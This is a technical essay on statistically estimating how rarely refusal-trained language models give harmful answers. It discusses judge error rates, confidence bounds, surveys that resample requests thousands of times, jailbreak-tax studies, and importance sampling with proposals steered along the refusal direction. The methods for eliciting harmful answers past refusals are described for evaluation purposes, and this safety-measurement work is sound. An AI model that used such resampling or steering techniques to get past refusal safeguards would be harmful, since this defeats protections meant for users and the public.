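Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. With one answer per request, none of their three judges labelled any answer harmful. The researchers then sampled 100 answers per request at temperature 0.8, their software's default. A keyword judge, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as harmful, labelled at least one answer harmful for every request. A trained classifier did so for 80% of requests, and a language model following a written rubric did so for 50%. Manual inspection found at least one harmful answer for about 42% of requests.

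The manual figure is a weak standard. Nguyen and colleagues call it an informal observation based on an author's subjective judgment, made without a formal labeling procedure. The manual judgments agreed well with the rubric judge on the cases it had counted as successes, but this is weaker evidence about any successes the rubric judge missed. Even so, the informality can hardly explain a gap of 58 percentage points. Some of the answers were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request, and a keyword judge can't distinguish these from real help.

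More sophisticated judges can make the same mistake. According to *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the safety classifier Llama Guard often flagged nonsensical answers as unsafe, while a classifier built to screen out irrelevant text did better. High temperatures produce more nonsense, so if the measured harmful rate rises with temperature, the increase may come from the judge's errors rather than from more harmful answers.

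Which judge is more lenient can also depend on how the request is presented. In the main benchmark of Nguyen and colleagues, when requests were translated into a less common language, the classifier labeled 63% of cases as successes and the rubric judge 3%. When requests were embedded in fiction, the classifier labeled none as successes and the rubric judge 37%.

A verdict of "not harmful" is also ambiguous. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) describes an automated audit of 200 Chinese and Hindi answers that a judge had labelled not harmful. Only 40% were genuine refusals. In about half, the model had declined because of the language or had failed to produce a usable answer. A low rate of harmful answers can therefore result from incompetence rather than refusal training.

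Comparisons with human labels give a rough idea of judges' error rates. For *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, people labeled 500 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe answers, or 14%, and missed 3 of the 186 unsafe ones. The opposite error was more common in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), where the judge missed 26 harmful answers among the 270 checked. The paper reports this as a false-negative rate of 9.6%, but that is a share of all 270 answers, not just the harmful ones. Its other figures imply that the judge missed about 13% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones.

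In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), four automated safety judges did little better than chance against human labels. The test was unusually hard because people labeled only answers that another judge had flagged, which left out most obvious refusals. The judges would surely do better on a random sample, but the result is still worrying because the flagged answers determine an estimate of tail mass. Combining judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

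### Correcting the estimate

Let h be the true tail mass, s the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and f the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The judge then flags a fraction

r = s·h + f·(1 − h)

of all answers. Suppose that h is 10^-4, f is 10^-3 and the judge never misses a harmful answer. Then r is about 0.0011, or eleven times the true rate, and only about 9% of the flagged answers are harmful.

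A high precision in a published test gives little reassurance here. The judge in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* was right about 94% of the answers it flagged, but roughly 70% of the answers in that test were harmful. With the same error rates and a tail mass of 10^-4, fewer than one flagged answer in a thousand would be harmful. (The judge would probably make fewer mistakes on plain refusals, which are most of what a refusal-trained model produces.)

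False positives also build up when an evaluator counts any flagged answer as a success for the whole request. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly count 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 harmless answers to each, if its errors were independent. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that sampled up to 10,000 answers per request looked like the best of those compared, but had the lowest success rate once the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision.

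Solving the equation for h gives a correction:

h = (r − f) / (s − f).

The formula goes back to work by Rogan and Gladen in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges, with s and f estimated from answers that both people and the judge have labeled. It works well when harmful answers are common. When they are rare, almost everything depends on f. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, even with unlimited judged answers, the standard error is about

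√(f(1 − f)/m) / (s − f),

where m is the number of harmless answers that people have labeled. In the example above, getting the standard error down to half of h would take about 400,000 labels.

A small error in f can also ruin the estimate. If the evaluator's labels put f at 0.001 but its true value for this model is 0.0012, the corrected tail mass is three times too high. If the true value is 0.0008, the estimate is negative. Lee and colleagues argue that the correction is unbiased even when the labeled and test answers come from different distributions, but that requires s and f to be the same in both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a mismatch can severely amplify the bias when the judge is weak, and that using the same labels to compare two models is risky because the judge may err differently on each.

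When harm is rare, checking the flagged answers by hand takes much less work. Suppose the judge flags 1,100 of a million answers, and a person reads a random 400 of those and finds 36 harmful. The estimated tail mass is 0.0011 × 36/400, or about 10^-4, with a standard error of about 16% of that estimate. The person shouldn't know which model wrote each answer, and a second person should label some of the same answers, because people disagree about harm too.

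This estimate leaves out any harmful answers that the judge missed. Reading a few thousand unflagged answers at random won't settle the matter, since finding no harm among them would still be compatible with a miss rate several times the estimate. If the judge gives scores, the evaluator can sort all the answers into bands by score and read a larger share of those that the judge nearly flagged. The estimate is then

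h = Σ_k w_k g_k,

where w_k is band k's share of all the answers and g_k is the harmful share of those read from it. Harmful answers that the judge scores as completely safe may still escape.

### Whether harmful-looking answers are correct

Judges of harm usually don't test whether an answer would work. The rubric that Nguyen and colleagues used gives marks for being specific and convincing, so a wrong answer can get full marks if it is detailed and confident. The human labelers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* could likewise mark an answer as harmful even if its instructions would fail. This matters a great deal for technical instructions, but not much for hate speech or defamation, where the text itself does the harm.

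Checking real instructions takes expertise, and it may be dangerous. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem with questions that had known answers. They took mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, and made Llama 3.1 models refuse them through standing instructions or fine-tuning. They then got past the refusals with eight existing methods and marked the answers. Their measure of the damage is

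(A − B) / A,

where A is the original model's accuracy and B is the accuracy of the answers obtained despite the refusals. Outright refusals don't count toward B, so the measure separates getting an answer from getting a correct one.

Some methods preserved almost all of the original accuracy, while the worst lost up to 92% of it on mathematics. Methods that were similarly successful at getting answers could differ widely in how many of those answers were correct. Larger models did no better than small ones. Nikolić and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing safeguards, using mathematics problems reworded to mention harmful subjects. Accuracy was up to 26% lower than on problems reworded to mention harmless subjects such as unicorns.

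This is further evidence of suppression, because a model that answers nearly as well as before once its refusal is bypassed hasn't lost the capability. The heavy losses came from the bypass methods, some of which rewrote or translated the question. The same model could answer correctly when the researchers used a different method, so the losses don't point to removal. The main limitation is that the researchers added most of these refusals artificially, with an instruction or with fewer than 10,000 training examples. A developer's full safety training may do more damage.

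More recent models lose less. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models on harmless biology questions. The average loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort. Losses were larger on questions that required more reasoning.

Neither study graded the rare answers that a model gives when someone simply repeats a refused request. An evaluator could do this with the design of Nikolić and colleagues by training a model to refuse questions with known answers, sampling each question thousands of times, and grading every answer the model gives instead of refusing. If one in ten of these answers were correct, a tail mass of 0.001 for answers of any kind would mean a tail mass of 0.0001 for correct ones.

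## Counting harmful outputs in repeated samples

The simplest way to estimate a tail mass is to send the model the same request many times and count the harmful answers. If c of n independent answers are harmful, the estimated rate is c/n. When harm is rare, the standard error is about 1/√c of the estimate, so 25 harmful answers give a standard error of about 20%. Collecting that many takes about 25,000 samples if the true rate is 10^-3, and about 25 million if it is 10^-6.

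### The chance of at least one harmful answer

Someone who wants a harmful answer can keep asking. If each try independently has probability p of producing one, the chance of at least one in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.01, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, this is 1% for one try and about 60% for 90.

An evaluator doesn't know p, and putting c/n in its place gives an answer that is too low on average. The reason is that (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, so random errors in c/n raise its average value and lower the estimated chance of harm. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, corrected for this when they tested Codex, an early OpenAI model that writes computer programs. They were counting programs that worked, but the mathematics is the same for harmful answers. Their estimate is

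1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain no harmful answer. Any k of the n samples are as good as k fresh tries, so the estimate is unbiased.

Suppose that 2 of 200 answers are harmful and the evaluator wants the chance of harm in 64 tries. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

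1 − (136 × 135) / (200 × 199) ≈ 0.54.

Using 0.01 for p in the simpler formula gives 0.47. But an unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. With two harmful answers in 200, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.12% to 3.6%, so the chance of at least one harmful answer in 64 tries could be from about 7% to 90%.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists two conditions for using the estimate: the samples must be independent, and n should be fairly large compared with k. When k equals n, the estimate is always 0 or 1, and when k is greater than n, the formula can't be used. Independence can fail if, for example, a fixed random seed makes the software return the same text every time.

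The evaluator also has to choose n in advance. Stopping at the first harmful answer and estimating the rate as one divided by the number of samples gives a result that is too high on average. If the true rate is 10^-3, the average estimate is nearly seven times that.

Evaluators usually average the chance of harm over many requests, so which model looks safer can depend on k, the number of samples per request. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) illustrates this with two imaginary sets of three programming problems. The chances of solving each problem on one try are 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9 in the first set, and 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25 in the second. With a single try, the average is 53% for the first set and 13% for the second. With eleven or more tries, the second set has the higher average, because the model almost never solves one of the problems in the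 first set. Similarly, a model with a high chance of harm on only a few requests can look worse than another model when each request is sampled a few times, and better when it is sampled many times.

Temperature also matters more with repeated tries. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of the smaller Codex models was 0.2 with one try and 0.8 with 100, because more varied answers raised the chance that at least one would work. A temperature that makes a model look safe on single answers may therefore be a poor choice if users can ask again.

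### Upper bounds and the rule of three

Often the evaluator finds no harmful answers and wants to know how high the true rate could still be. The standard tool is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. It is the highest rate p at which a count of c or fewer would still have probability α, where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. If c is zero, that probability is (1 − p)^n, so the bound is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

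Statisticians call this the rule of three. (For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.)

By this rule, 10,000 samples with no harmful answers show only that the rate is probably below about 3 × 10^-4. If the true rate were 10^-4, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no harmful answers in 10,000 samples. Ruling out a rate of 10^-6 takes about three million samples with no harmful answers.

Drug regulators have long used the same rule for side effects that didn't appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect seem more common than it is. The same is true of harmful answers, because the bound for a clean run depends only on the number of samples. If an evaluator samples one request 100 times and another 10,000 times and sees no harmful answers, the bounds are 3% and 0.03%, even if the model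 is equally safe on both.

A two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval also gives a lower limit. It allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its upper limit for a clean run is slightly higher, at 3.7/n. With 10,000 samples, the 95% intervals are:

| Harmful answers | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 3.7 × 10^-4 |
| 1 | 10^-4 | 2.5 × 10^-6 to 5.6 × 10^-4 |
| 10 | 10^-3 | 4.8 × 10^-4 to 1.8 × 10^-3 |
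| 100 | 10^-2 | 8.1 × 10^-3 to 1.2 × 10^-2 |

A single harmful answer pins the rate down very poorly, since the ends of the interval differ by a factor of more than 200.

These confidence levels apply to one request at a time. An evaluator who calculates 95% upper bounds for 313 requests should expect up to about 16 of them to be too low. To be 95% confident that all 313 bounds hold, the evaluator can divide α by 313, which raises the bound for a request with no harmful outputs in n samples from 3/n to 8.7/n.

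### Bounds for graded judges

Scholten and colleagues built these ideas into a general method for evaluating language models, which they developed mainly to test unlearning. For a judge that answers yes or no, they use the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, written as

B(1 − α; c + 1, n − c),

the (1 − α) quantile of a beta distribution with those two parameters. In their experiments, n is 1,024 and α is 0.01. The lowest bound they can get, when no answer is harmful, is therefore about 0.45%.

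Other judges give each answer a score between 0 and 1. For these, Scholten and colleagues bound the probability that an answer scores above some level x:

Pr(score > x) ≤ (share of samples scoring above x) + √(ln(1/α) / 2n).

The bound comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the observed distribution of scores is likely to be from the true one, whatever its shape. The bound holds for every x at once, so the evaluator can look at the scores before choosing a cutoff. Scholten and colleagues use the same inequality to bound the average score and its standard deviation.

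This flexibility makes the bound looser when harm is rare. With 1,024 samples and 99% confidence, the square-root term is 0.047, so the bound can't fall below 4.7% even if every answer scores zero. That is about ten times the lowest bound possible with a yes-or-no judge. Reducing the term to 10^-3 takes about 2.3 million samples, while a yes-or-no judge would need only about 4,600 samples, all harmless, to reach the same bound.

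An evaluator looking for rare harm does better to fix a cutoff in advance and count each answer as either harmful or not. If the judge has only five possible scores, the evaluator can also easily choose the cutoff after scoring, by calculating a Clopper–Pearson bound for each of the four possible cutoffs with α divided by four. With 1,024 answers that all score zero, the bound is about 0.6% at every cutoff.

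Scholten and colleagues used their method to test refusals on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set. They sampled 1,024 answers per request from each of three small open models, Phi-1.5, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B, and scored each answer by a classifier's estimate of how likely it was to be toxic. On the individual requests they plotted, the sampled answers had a much higher average score than the greedy answer for all three models. They also calculated the yes-or-no bound for all 100 requests and concluded that none of the models was robust under sampling, although greedy decoding generally suggested that they were robust.

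The averages are better evidence for this than the bounds, because an upper bound is above zero even when every sampled answer is harmless. The results apply only to top-p sampling at 0.9 and the first 128 tokens of each answer.

### Ten thousand answers per request

Angell and colleagues did a much larger survey, partly to check their faster estimator. They used 313 requests from StrongREJECT, another public set of harmful requests, without any jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). For each request, they collected one greedy answer and 10,000 answers at temperature 1 from each of five safety-trained models, which came to more than 15 million sampled answers. The table shows the share of requests for which at least one answer scored 0.75 or more for harm.

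| Model | Greedy decoding | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo, the safest model by this measure, the greedy figure represents one request and the sampled figure represents about 56 requests. Four of the five models also look almost equally safe under greedy decoding but differ widely under repeated sampling.

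The ranking also changed with the number of samples. At lower sample counts, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request the order reversed. This would happen if Qwen had more requests with a fairly high tail mass and Llama had more with a very low one. The first ranking matters more if most people ask once or twice, and the second if someone is willing to ask thousands of times.

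These shares measure how many requests produced at least one harmful answer, not how often each request did, so a request with one harmful answer in 10,000 samples counts the same as one with 5,000. The survey also misses many requests that produce harmful answers very rarely. If a request produces them at a rate of 10^-5, 10,000 samples have only about a 10% chance of including one, so the shares would probably keep rising with more samples.

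Judge error could have inflated the figures, but the Olmo result limits how much. If false alarms were equally likely on every request, a rate above about 2 in 100,000 would have led the judge to flag more of Olmo's requests than it did. False alarms alone could produce Llama 3.1 8B's 74% only if the judge's false-alarm rate on Llama's answers were about seven times that.

Angell and colleagues acknowledge that even 10,000 samples give unreliable estimates for the rarest harmful answers. As an example, they give a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of 4.8 × 10^-4 to 1.8 × 10^-4 for an estimated rate of 10^-3, which must be a mistake because the upper end is below both the lower end and the estimate.

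An estimate of 10^-3 means 10 harmful answers in 10,000. The lower end of the correct interval is 4.8 × 10^-4, the rate at which 10 or more harmful answers would have a probability of 2.5%. The upper end is 1.8 × 10^-3, the rate at which 10 or fewer would have that probability, so the interval spans nearly a factor of four. The printed upper end is ten times too small, presumably because of a typing error in the exponent. The mistake doesn't affect the survey's results.

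### Why some estimates settle after 20 to 50 samples

Other recent work suggests that far fewer samples are enough. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) found that estimated failure rates stabilized after about 20 to 50 samples per request. Broadwater reports the same range in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), but that paper describes the same research, so it isn't independent confirmation.

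Broadwater tested four models, including GPT-4o, on 90 requests covering 18 kinds of risk, sampling each request 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. At temperature 0, the judge labeled 5.4% of answers from Gemma 3N E4B and 1.3% of answers from GPT-OSS-20B harmful. Broadwater's main measure also counts gibberish and answers that sidestep a harmful request without explicitly refusing it, which raises the rates to 19.5% and 7.8%.

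At a rate of 5.4%, 20 samples for each of 90 requests should contain about 97 harmful answers. That is enough to estimate the average rate on those requests with a standard error of about 10% of the rate, so the running estimate settles. If the rate were 10^-4, the same 1,800 answers would have an 84% chance of containing no harmful ones, and even with 100 samples per request the chance would be 41%. If no harmful answers appeared, the running estimate would stay at zero, which is stable but wrong. A stable estimate is therefore reassuring only if the evaluator has already seen a reasonable number of harmful answers.

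Estimates for individual requests can also be poor even when the average is stable. If a model gives a harmful answer to a request 5% of the time, 50 samples will contain 2.5 harmful answers on average, and none about 8% of the time. Repeated samples at temperature 0 add even less information, because a model should give nearly the same answer each time. Broadwater warns that correlated answers can make uncertainty estimates too low.

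Broadwater also argues that testing with only a few samples underestimates how often models fail. This is misleading as a claim about rates, since c/n is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate even with one sample per request. The share of requests with at least one failure does rise with more samples, and Angell and colleagues counted that share.

Broadwater's main example doesn't support the argument either. With three samples per request, Gemma got an average safety score of 0.978 out of 1, yet with 100 samples it failed 19.5% of the time. But under the same scoring rule, the labels from the 100-sample test give an average safety score of about 0.88. The requests and temperature were the same in both tests, so taking more samples shouldn't have lowered the average that much. Some other difference in procedure is a more likely explanation.

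Broadwater's figures suggest how much it would cost to count rare failures. Generating and judging 50 samples for each of 225 requests would cost about $0.95. At that price, the three million samples needed to rule out a failure rate of 10^-6 would cost about $250 for one request, or about $79,000 per model for all 313 requests in Angell and colleagues' survey. Larger models would cost much more. The judge would also have to be nearly perfect, because one false alarm per million answers would leave only a 5% chance that three million harmless answers all pass.

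### Suppression and knowledge

The survey by Angell and colleagues is strong evidence that a model that refuses a harmful request is often able to answer it but unlikely to. The requests, wording and settings stayed the same across all 10,000 samples, so whether a model refused or gave a harmful answer depended only on chance. Nguyen and colleagues interpret their test, with 100 samples per request, as a sign of "probabilistic suppression", but they call this a hypothesis and stress that it isn't direct evidence about what knowledge remains in the model's parameters.

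Their caution is justified, because some StrongREJECT requests ask for ways to demean people or spread prejudice, which almost any language model could supply. The results for the five models also suggest that the counts mostly measure something other than knowledge. Llama 3.2 1B was by far the smallest and surely didn't know the most, yet it gave harmful answers to nearly every request, probably because it was the least reliable at refusing.

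Low counts are even weaker evidence that a capability is gone. For about 82% of requests, Olmo gave no harmful answer in 10,000 samples. The count would be the same whether Olmo had lost the relevant knowledge, never had it, or still had it and refused very reliably. Suppression alone can push the rate far below what counting can detect. In the earlier example of penalized reward training, a reward gap of 20β left a tail mass of about one in a billion. An evaluator would need about three billion samples without a harmful answer to exclude a rate that low.

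Angell and colleagues sampled only the finished models, so their survey can't show how much refusal training reduced the rates of harmful outputs. Sampling earlier versions on the same requests would show the reduction.

Even if the requests required specialist knowledge and a judge checked the answers for correctness, 10,000 refusals would provide very little evidence about whether the model still had that knowledge. One correct and detailed answer in 10,000 samples would strongly suggest that it did, because the model could hardly have guessed the details.

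## Importance sampling for outputs too rare to count

Importance sampling estimates how often a rare event happens by simulating a version of the system in which it happens often, then correcting for the change. To measure the probability of rare harmful answers, an evaluator alters the original model (the target) to create one that gives such answers more readily (the proposal). The evaluator then samples answers from the proposal and weights each one by its probability under the target divided by its probability under the proposal. A few hundred samples from a good proposal can give an estimate as precise as a million samples from the target would, but a bad proposal can make the estimate far too low without any visible sign of error.

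### The estimator

The tail mass of a request x is H(x) = Σ P(y|x) J(x,y), where J is 1 for harmful answers and 0 for others. Let q(y|x) be the probability that the proposal gives to the same answer. Multiplying and dividing each term by q changes nothing:

H(x) = Σ q(y|x) · [P(y|x) / q(y|x)] · J(x,y).

This is an average over answers drawn from the proposal. So the evaluator draws n answers from q, has the judge label them, and calculates

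Ĥ = (1/n) Σ_i w_i J(x,y_i), where w_i = P(y_i|x) / q(y_i|x).

A harmful answer that is a thousand times as likely under the proposal as under the target has a weight of 1/1000. By the line above, each term in the average has an expected value of H(x), so the average does too, which makes the estimator unbiased for any number of samples.

The proof's one condition is that the proposal gives some probability to every harmful answer the target can give, because any harmful answer with q = 0 drops out of the sum. (Angell and colleagues state a stricter condition that also covers harmless answers, but those contribute nothing to the estimate.) Softmax meets the condition automatically, but top-p or top-k sampling from the proposal can break it.

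To calculate the log of a weight, the evaluator runs the finished answer through both networks and adds up log P − log q over its tokens. P must be the probability under the decoding settings of interest, and q under the settings that produced the sample. The same answers can give the tail mass at several temperatures, since only P needs recalculating.

The variance of the estimate is

(1/n) [Σ P(y|x)² J(x,y) / q(y|x) − H(x)²],

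and the proposal that minimizes it is

q*(y|x) = P(y|x) J(x,y) / H(x).

The ideal proposal, q*, is the target's own distribution restricted to harmful answers. Every weight then equals the tail mass H(x), so the variance is zero and a single sample gives H(x) exactly. Nobody can use q* directly, because computing its probabilities requires H(x), and sampling from it token by token requires the probability that each partial answer will end in harm. A good proposal still imitates q* by producing harmful answers in the same proportions as the target, which may be very different from producing the most harmful answers possible.

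### A proposal that works and one that misses most of the harm

Suppose the tail mass is 10^-4 and a proposal gives these harmful answers half the time, in the same relative proportions as the model. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 10^-4 / 0.5 = 2 × 10^-4. In 100 samples, about 50 will be harmful, so the estimate will be about 50 × (2 × 10^-4) / 100 = 10^-4. The number of harmful samples has a standard deviation of 5, so the relative error is 10%. Plain counting needs about a million samples for the same precision, because it has to find about 100 harmful answers.

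Now suppose that the target also has a 4 × 10^-4 probability of opening with an apology and then giving harmful help anyway. The evaluator built the proposal by steering the model away from apologies, so the proposal never produces such an answer. The true tail mass is 5 × 10^-4, but the estimate stays near 10^-4 and the reported error is still 10%.

A real proposal would give these answers some probability, perhaps one in a billion, which makes the estimator unbiased again. A run of 100 samples has a one in ten million chance of including such an answer. If it did, the answer would have a weight of 400,000 and push the estimate to 4,000, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. Every other run gives about 10^-4, so the average over all possible runs is correct only because it includes these rare, impossibly large estimates.

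Importance sampling is generally prone to this kind of error. The estimate is never negative and its average is the tail mass H(x), so by Markov's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 20 times H(x). Whatever the proposal, an evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the tail mass is at least a twentieth of the estimate, assuming that the judge is right. There is no similar limit on how far the tail mass can exceed the estimate, which is a problem for safety evaluators because they mainly want to know how bad things could be.

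Plain samples can help here. If the tail mass were 10^-4, 10,000 answers from the target would contain one harmful answer on average, and would contain five or more only about 0.4% of the time. The average is five if the apologizing answers are included.

### How Angell and colleagues build a proposal

Angell and colleagues build their proposal by steering a copy of the target model. For harmful requests, they weaken the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues described, using a number λ to set the strength of the steering. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers but also moves the proposal further from the target, which makes the importance weights more uneven. Two further adjustments bring the proposal closer to the target.

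One is mixing. At each step, the proposal draws its next token from

(1 − α) q_λ(y_t | x, y_<t) + α P(y_t | x, y_<t),

where q_λ is the steered model and α is between 0 and 1. Angell and colleagues note that any positive α keeps the KL divergence from the target to the proposal finite. That is a weak guarantee. Mixing limits the weight to 1/α per token, so with α = 0.1 the weight of a 200-token answer could in principle be as high as 10^200.

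Mixing whole answers would give a much stronger guarantee. If the evaluator drew each answer from the target with probability 0.1 and otherwise from the steered model, no weight could exceed 10. In the example with the apologizing answers, this would rule out absurd estimates, but the steered model would still miss most of the harmful answers. Getting the relative error down to 10% would therefore take about 1.6 million samples, eight times as many as plain counting.

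The other adjustment is switching, in which the proposal generates the first few tokens and the unaltered target generates the rest. After the switch, P and q are equal, so every later factor in the weight is exactly 1. Without a switch, small differences build up over a long answer. If the log of the ratio P/q has a standard deviation of 0.2 at each token, independently, then over 200 tokens the weights typically vary by a factor of about 17 in either direction, compared with about 1.6 if the switch comes after five tokens. Switching suits refusal-trained models because, as Qi and colleagues found, safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer.

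Switching also means that the target writes nearly all of each harmful answer. An accurate technical answer produced this way would therefore be evidence that refusal training suppressed the capability rather than removed it, just as an answer found by plain sampling would be.

To choose λ, α and the switching point, Angell and colleagues look for the proposal closest to the ideal one, as measured by KL(q*‖q). Writing out the divergence gives

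KL(q*‖q) = C − (1/H) Σ P(y|x) J(x,y) log q(y|x),

where neither C nor H depends on the choice of proposal. So it is enough to minimize

−(1/k) Σ_i w_i J(x,y_i) log q(y_i|x),

using k answers from a pool of proposals with random settings and weighting each answer by P divided by its probability under the pool. This is the cross-entropy method, a standard technique in rare-event simulation. It favors the candidate that gives the most probability to harmful answers that the target might plausibly write. The same k answers can score every candidate, so trying another setting requires no new samples.

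The researchers ran this search on 10% of the StrongREJECT requests and then used one proposal per model for all the requests. For each of the five models, the selected proposal had a lower mean squared error than proposals with other steering strengths. But the search has the same weakness as the estimator, because it uses only the answers in its pool. If no steered model ever apologizes and then helps, the search doesn't penalize any candidate for missing such answers.

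### How well the estimates have held up

The main test compared estimates from 1,000 proposal samples per request with the 10,000-sample counts from Angell and colleagues' survey, and most agreed closely. The researchers say their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples and can, for example, estimate a tail mass of around 10^-4 from 500.

That figure is largely the ratio of the sample sizes they compared, 10,000 to 1,000 or 500. The reduction could be much larger for rarer outputs, but the test couldn't have shown it. Computation also falls somewhat less than the number of samples, because the evaluator has to score each answer with two networks, and mixing requires running both at every step.

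They also tested whether the method works for behavior other than answering harmful requests. They tried to estimate how often Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B told users what they wanted to hear (sycophancy) and how often the models made up facts (hallucination). For each trait, they used 20 innocent but leading questions, such as one about the mating habits of an animal that doesn't exist. They steered the models toward each trait with a direction calculated from answers that showed it and answers that didn't. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for the trait, and an answer counted if both scores were at least 50.

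Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was greater for sycophancy, which was much rarer than hallucination in both models. The theory predicts this, since plain sampling works well enough for common behavior. The test used only twenty questions per trait, but it suggests the method doesn't depend on anything specific to refusals.

The evidence is weakest for the rarest outputs. The comparison on harmful requests leaves out every request for which the 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful answer, which is about 82% of the requests for Olmo 3 7B and about 73% for Phi-4. An evaluator would most want importance sampling for these requests.

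Dropping requests with zero harmful samples also distorts the comparison for the requests that remain. A request with a tail mass of 10^-5 stays in only if its 10,000 samples happen to include a harmful answer. The measured rate will then usually be 10^-4, so a correct estimate will look ten times too low. Dropping the zeros also removes a check against overestimates. If importance sampling put the tail mass at 10^-3 and 10,000 plain samples were all harmless, the estimate would almost certainly be too high.

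Some of the published estimates are far smaller than the researchers could have checked. For one request, the estimated tail mass is 5 × 10^-12 for Phi-4 and 1.4 × 10^-7 for Llama 3.1 8B. Confirming the Phi-4 estimate by counting would take around 200 billion samples for each harmful answer. By the Markov argument, that estimate supports a lower limit of about 2.5 × 10^-13. If the 10,000 plain samples for the request were all harmless, they support an upper limit of about 3 × 10^-4. The two limits differ by a factor of about a billion, and the published tests don't show where in that range the true value lies.

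For the same request, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B is exactly zero. The true value can't be zero, so the proposal probably produced no harmful answers. If a thousand samples from the proposal are all harmless, then by the rule of three the proposal's rate of harm is probably below 0.3%, but we can infer very little from this about the target's rate.

Angell and colleagues tested only single requests to models that answer without reasoning first. They explain how to extend the method to reasoning models by weighting the reasoning and the answer together. The formula is simple, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and each steered token makes the weights vary more. For conversations, the weight becomes a product over all the model's turns, and the evaluator also needs a simulated user.

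### Diagnostics

An evaluator who reports an importance sampling estimate should report how evenly the weights are spread. The usual measure is the effective sample size, here calculated from harmful answers only:

ESS = (Σ w_i J_i)² / Σ (w_i J_i)².

If 50 harmful answers have equal weights, the effective sample size (ESS) is 50. If one of them accounts for 90% of the total weight, it falls to about 1.2. The reported relative error is √(1/ESS − 1/n), which is 10% in the worked example.

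This error estimate can't reliably show whether the evaluator has drawn enough samples. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove that for any tolerance, there is a single sample size at which the reported variance will probably be below that tolerance, whatever the problem. Some problems need far more samples than that, so the test must sometimes pass too early. The theorem's sample size is astronomically large, but they found the same fault in a small simulation that used batches of 100 tosses of a fair coin to study a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The reported error stayed fairly small up to a million samples, even when the actual error showed that the estimate hadn't settled.

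They propose averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated runs, and trusting the estimate only if this average falls below a threshold such as 1%. This measure detected the problem in the coin simulation, but they also give an example in which it fails. The proposal picks evenly from N items, while the target puts just over half its probability on one item and spreads the rest evenly over the others. Until the proposal picks that one item, all the weights are equal and the largest share is tiny. If N is a million, 1,000 samples have a 99.9% chance of missing the item that holds more than half of the target's probability.

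The apologizing answers in the earlier example illustrate the same problem. No statistic calculated from the importance weights can detect a kind of answer that never appears in the sample, so the evaluator needs checks that don't depend on the sample.

One such check is to repeat the estimate with proposals built in different ways. Besides steering, Angell and colleagues mention prompting, fine-tuning and altering features found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations into simpler parts. When the estimates disagree, the higher one deserves more attention, because these estimates tend to be too low. The evaluator can also pool the samples. Suppose another proposal gives the apologizing answers half the time and never gives the others. By itself it would put the tail mass at 4 × 10^-4. Averaging the two estimates gives 2.5 × 10^-4, which is still too low. But if the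 evaluator draws half the samples from each proposal and divides P by the average of the two proposals' probabilities, the estimate is the correct 5 × 10^-4. Agreement between proposals is less reassuring if they are all variations on the same steering method.

Harmful answers from the target itself provide another check. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, prove an exact condition for the estimate to converge as the event becomes rarer. Take a random harmful answer Y from the target and calculate

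P(Y|x) / [q(Y|x) H(x) n].

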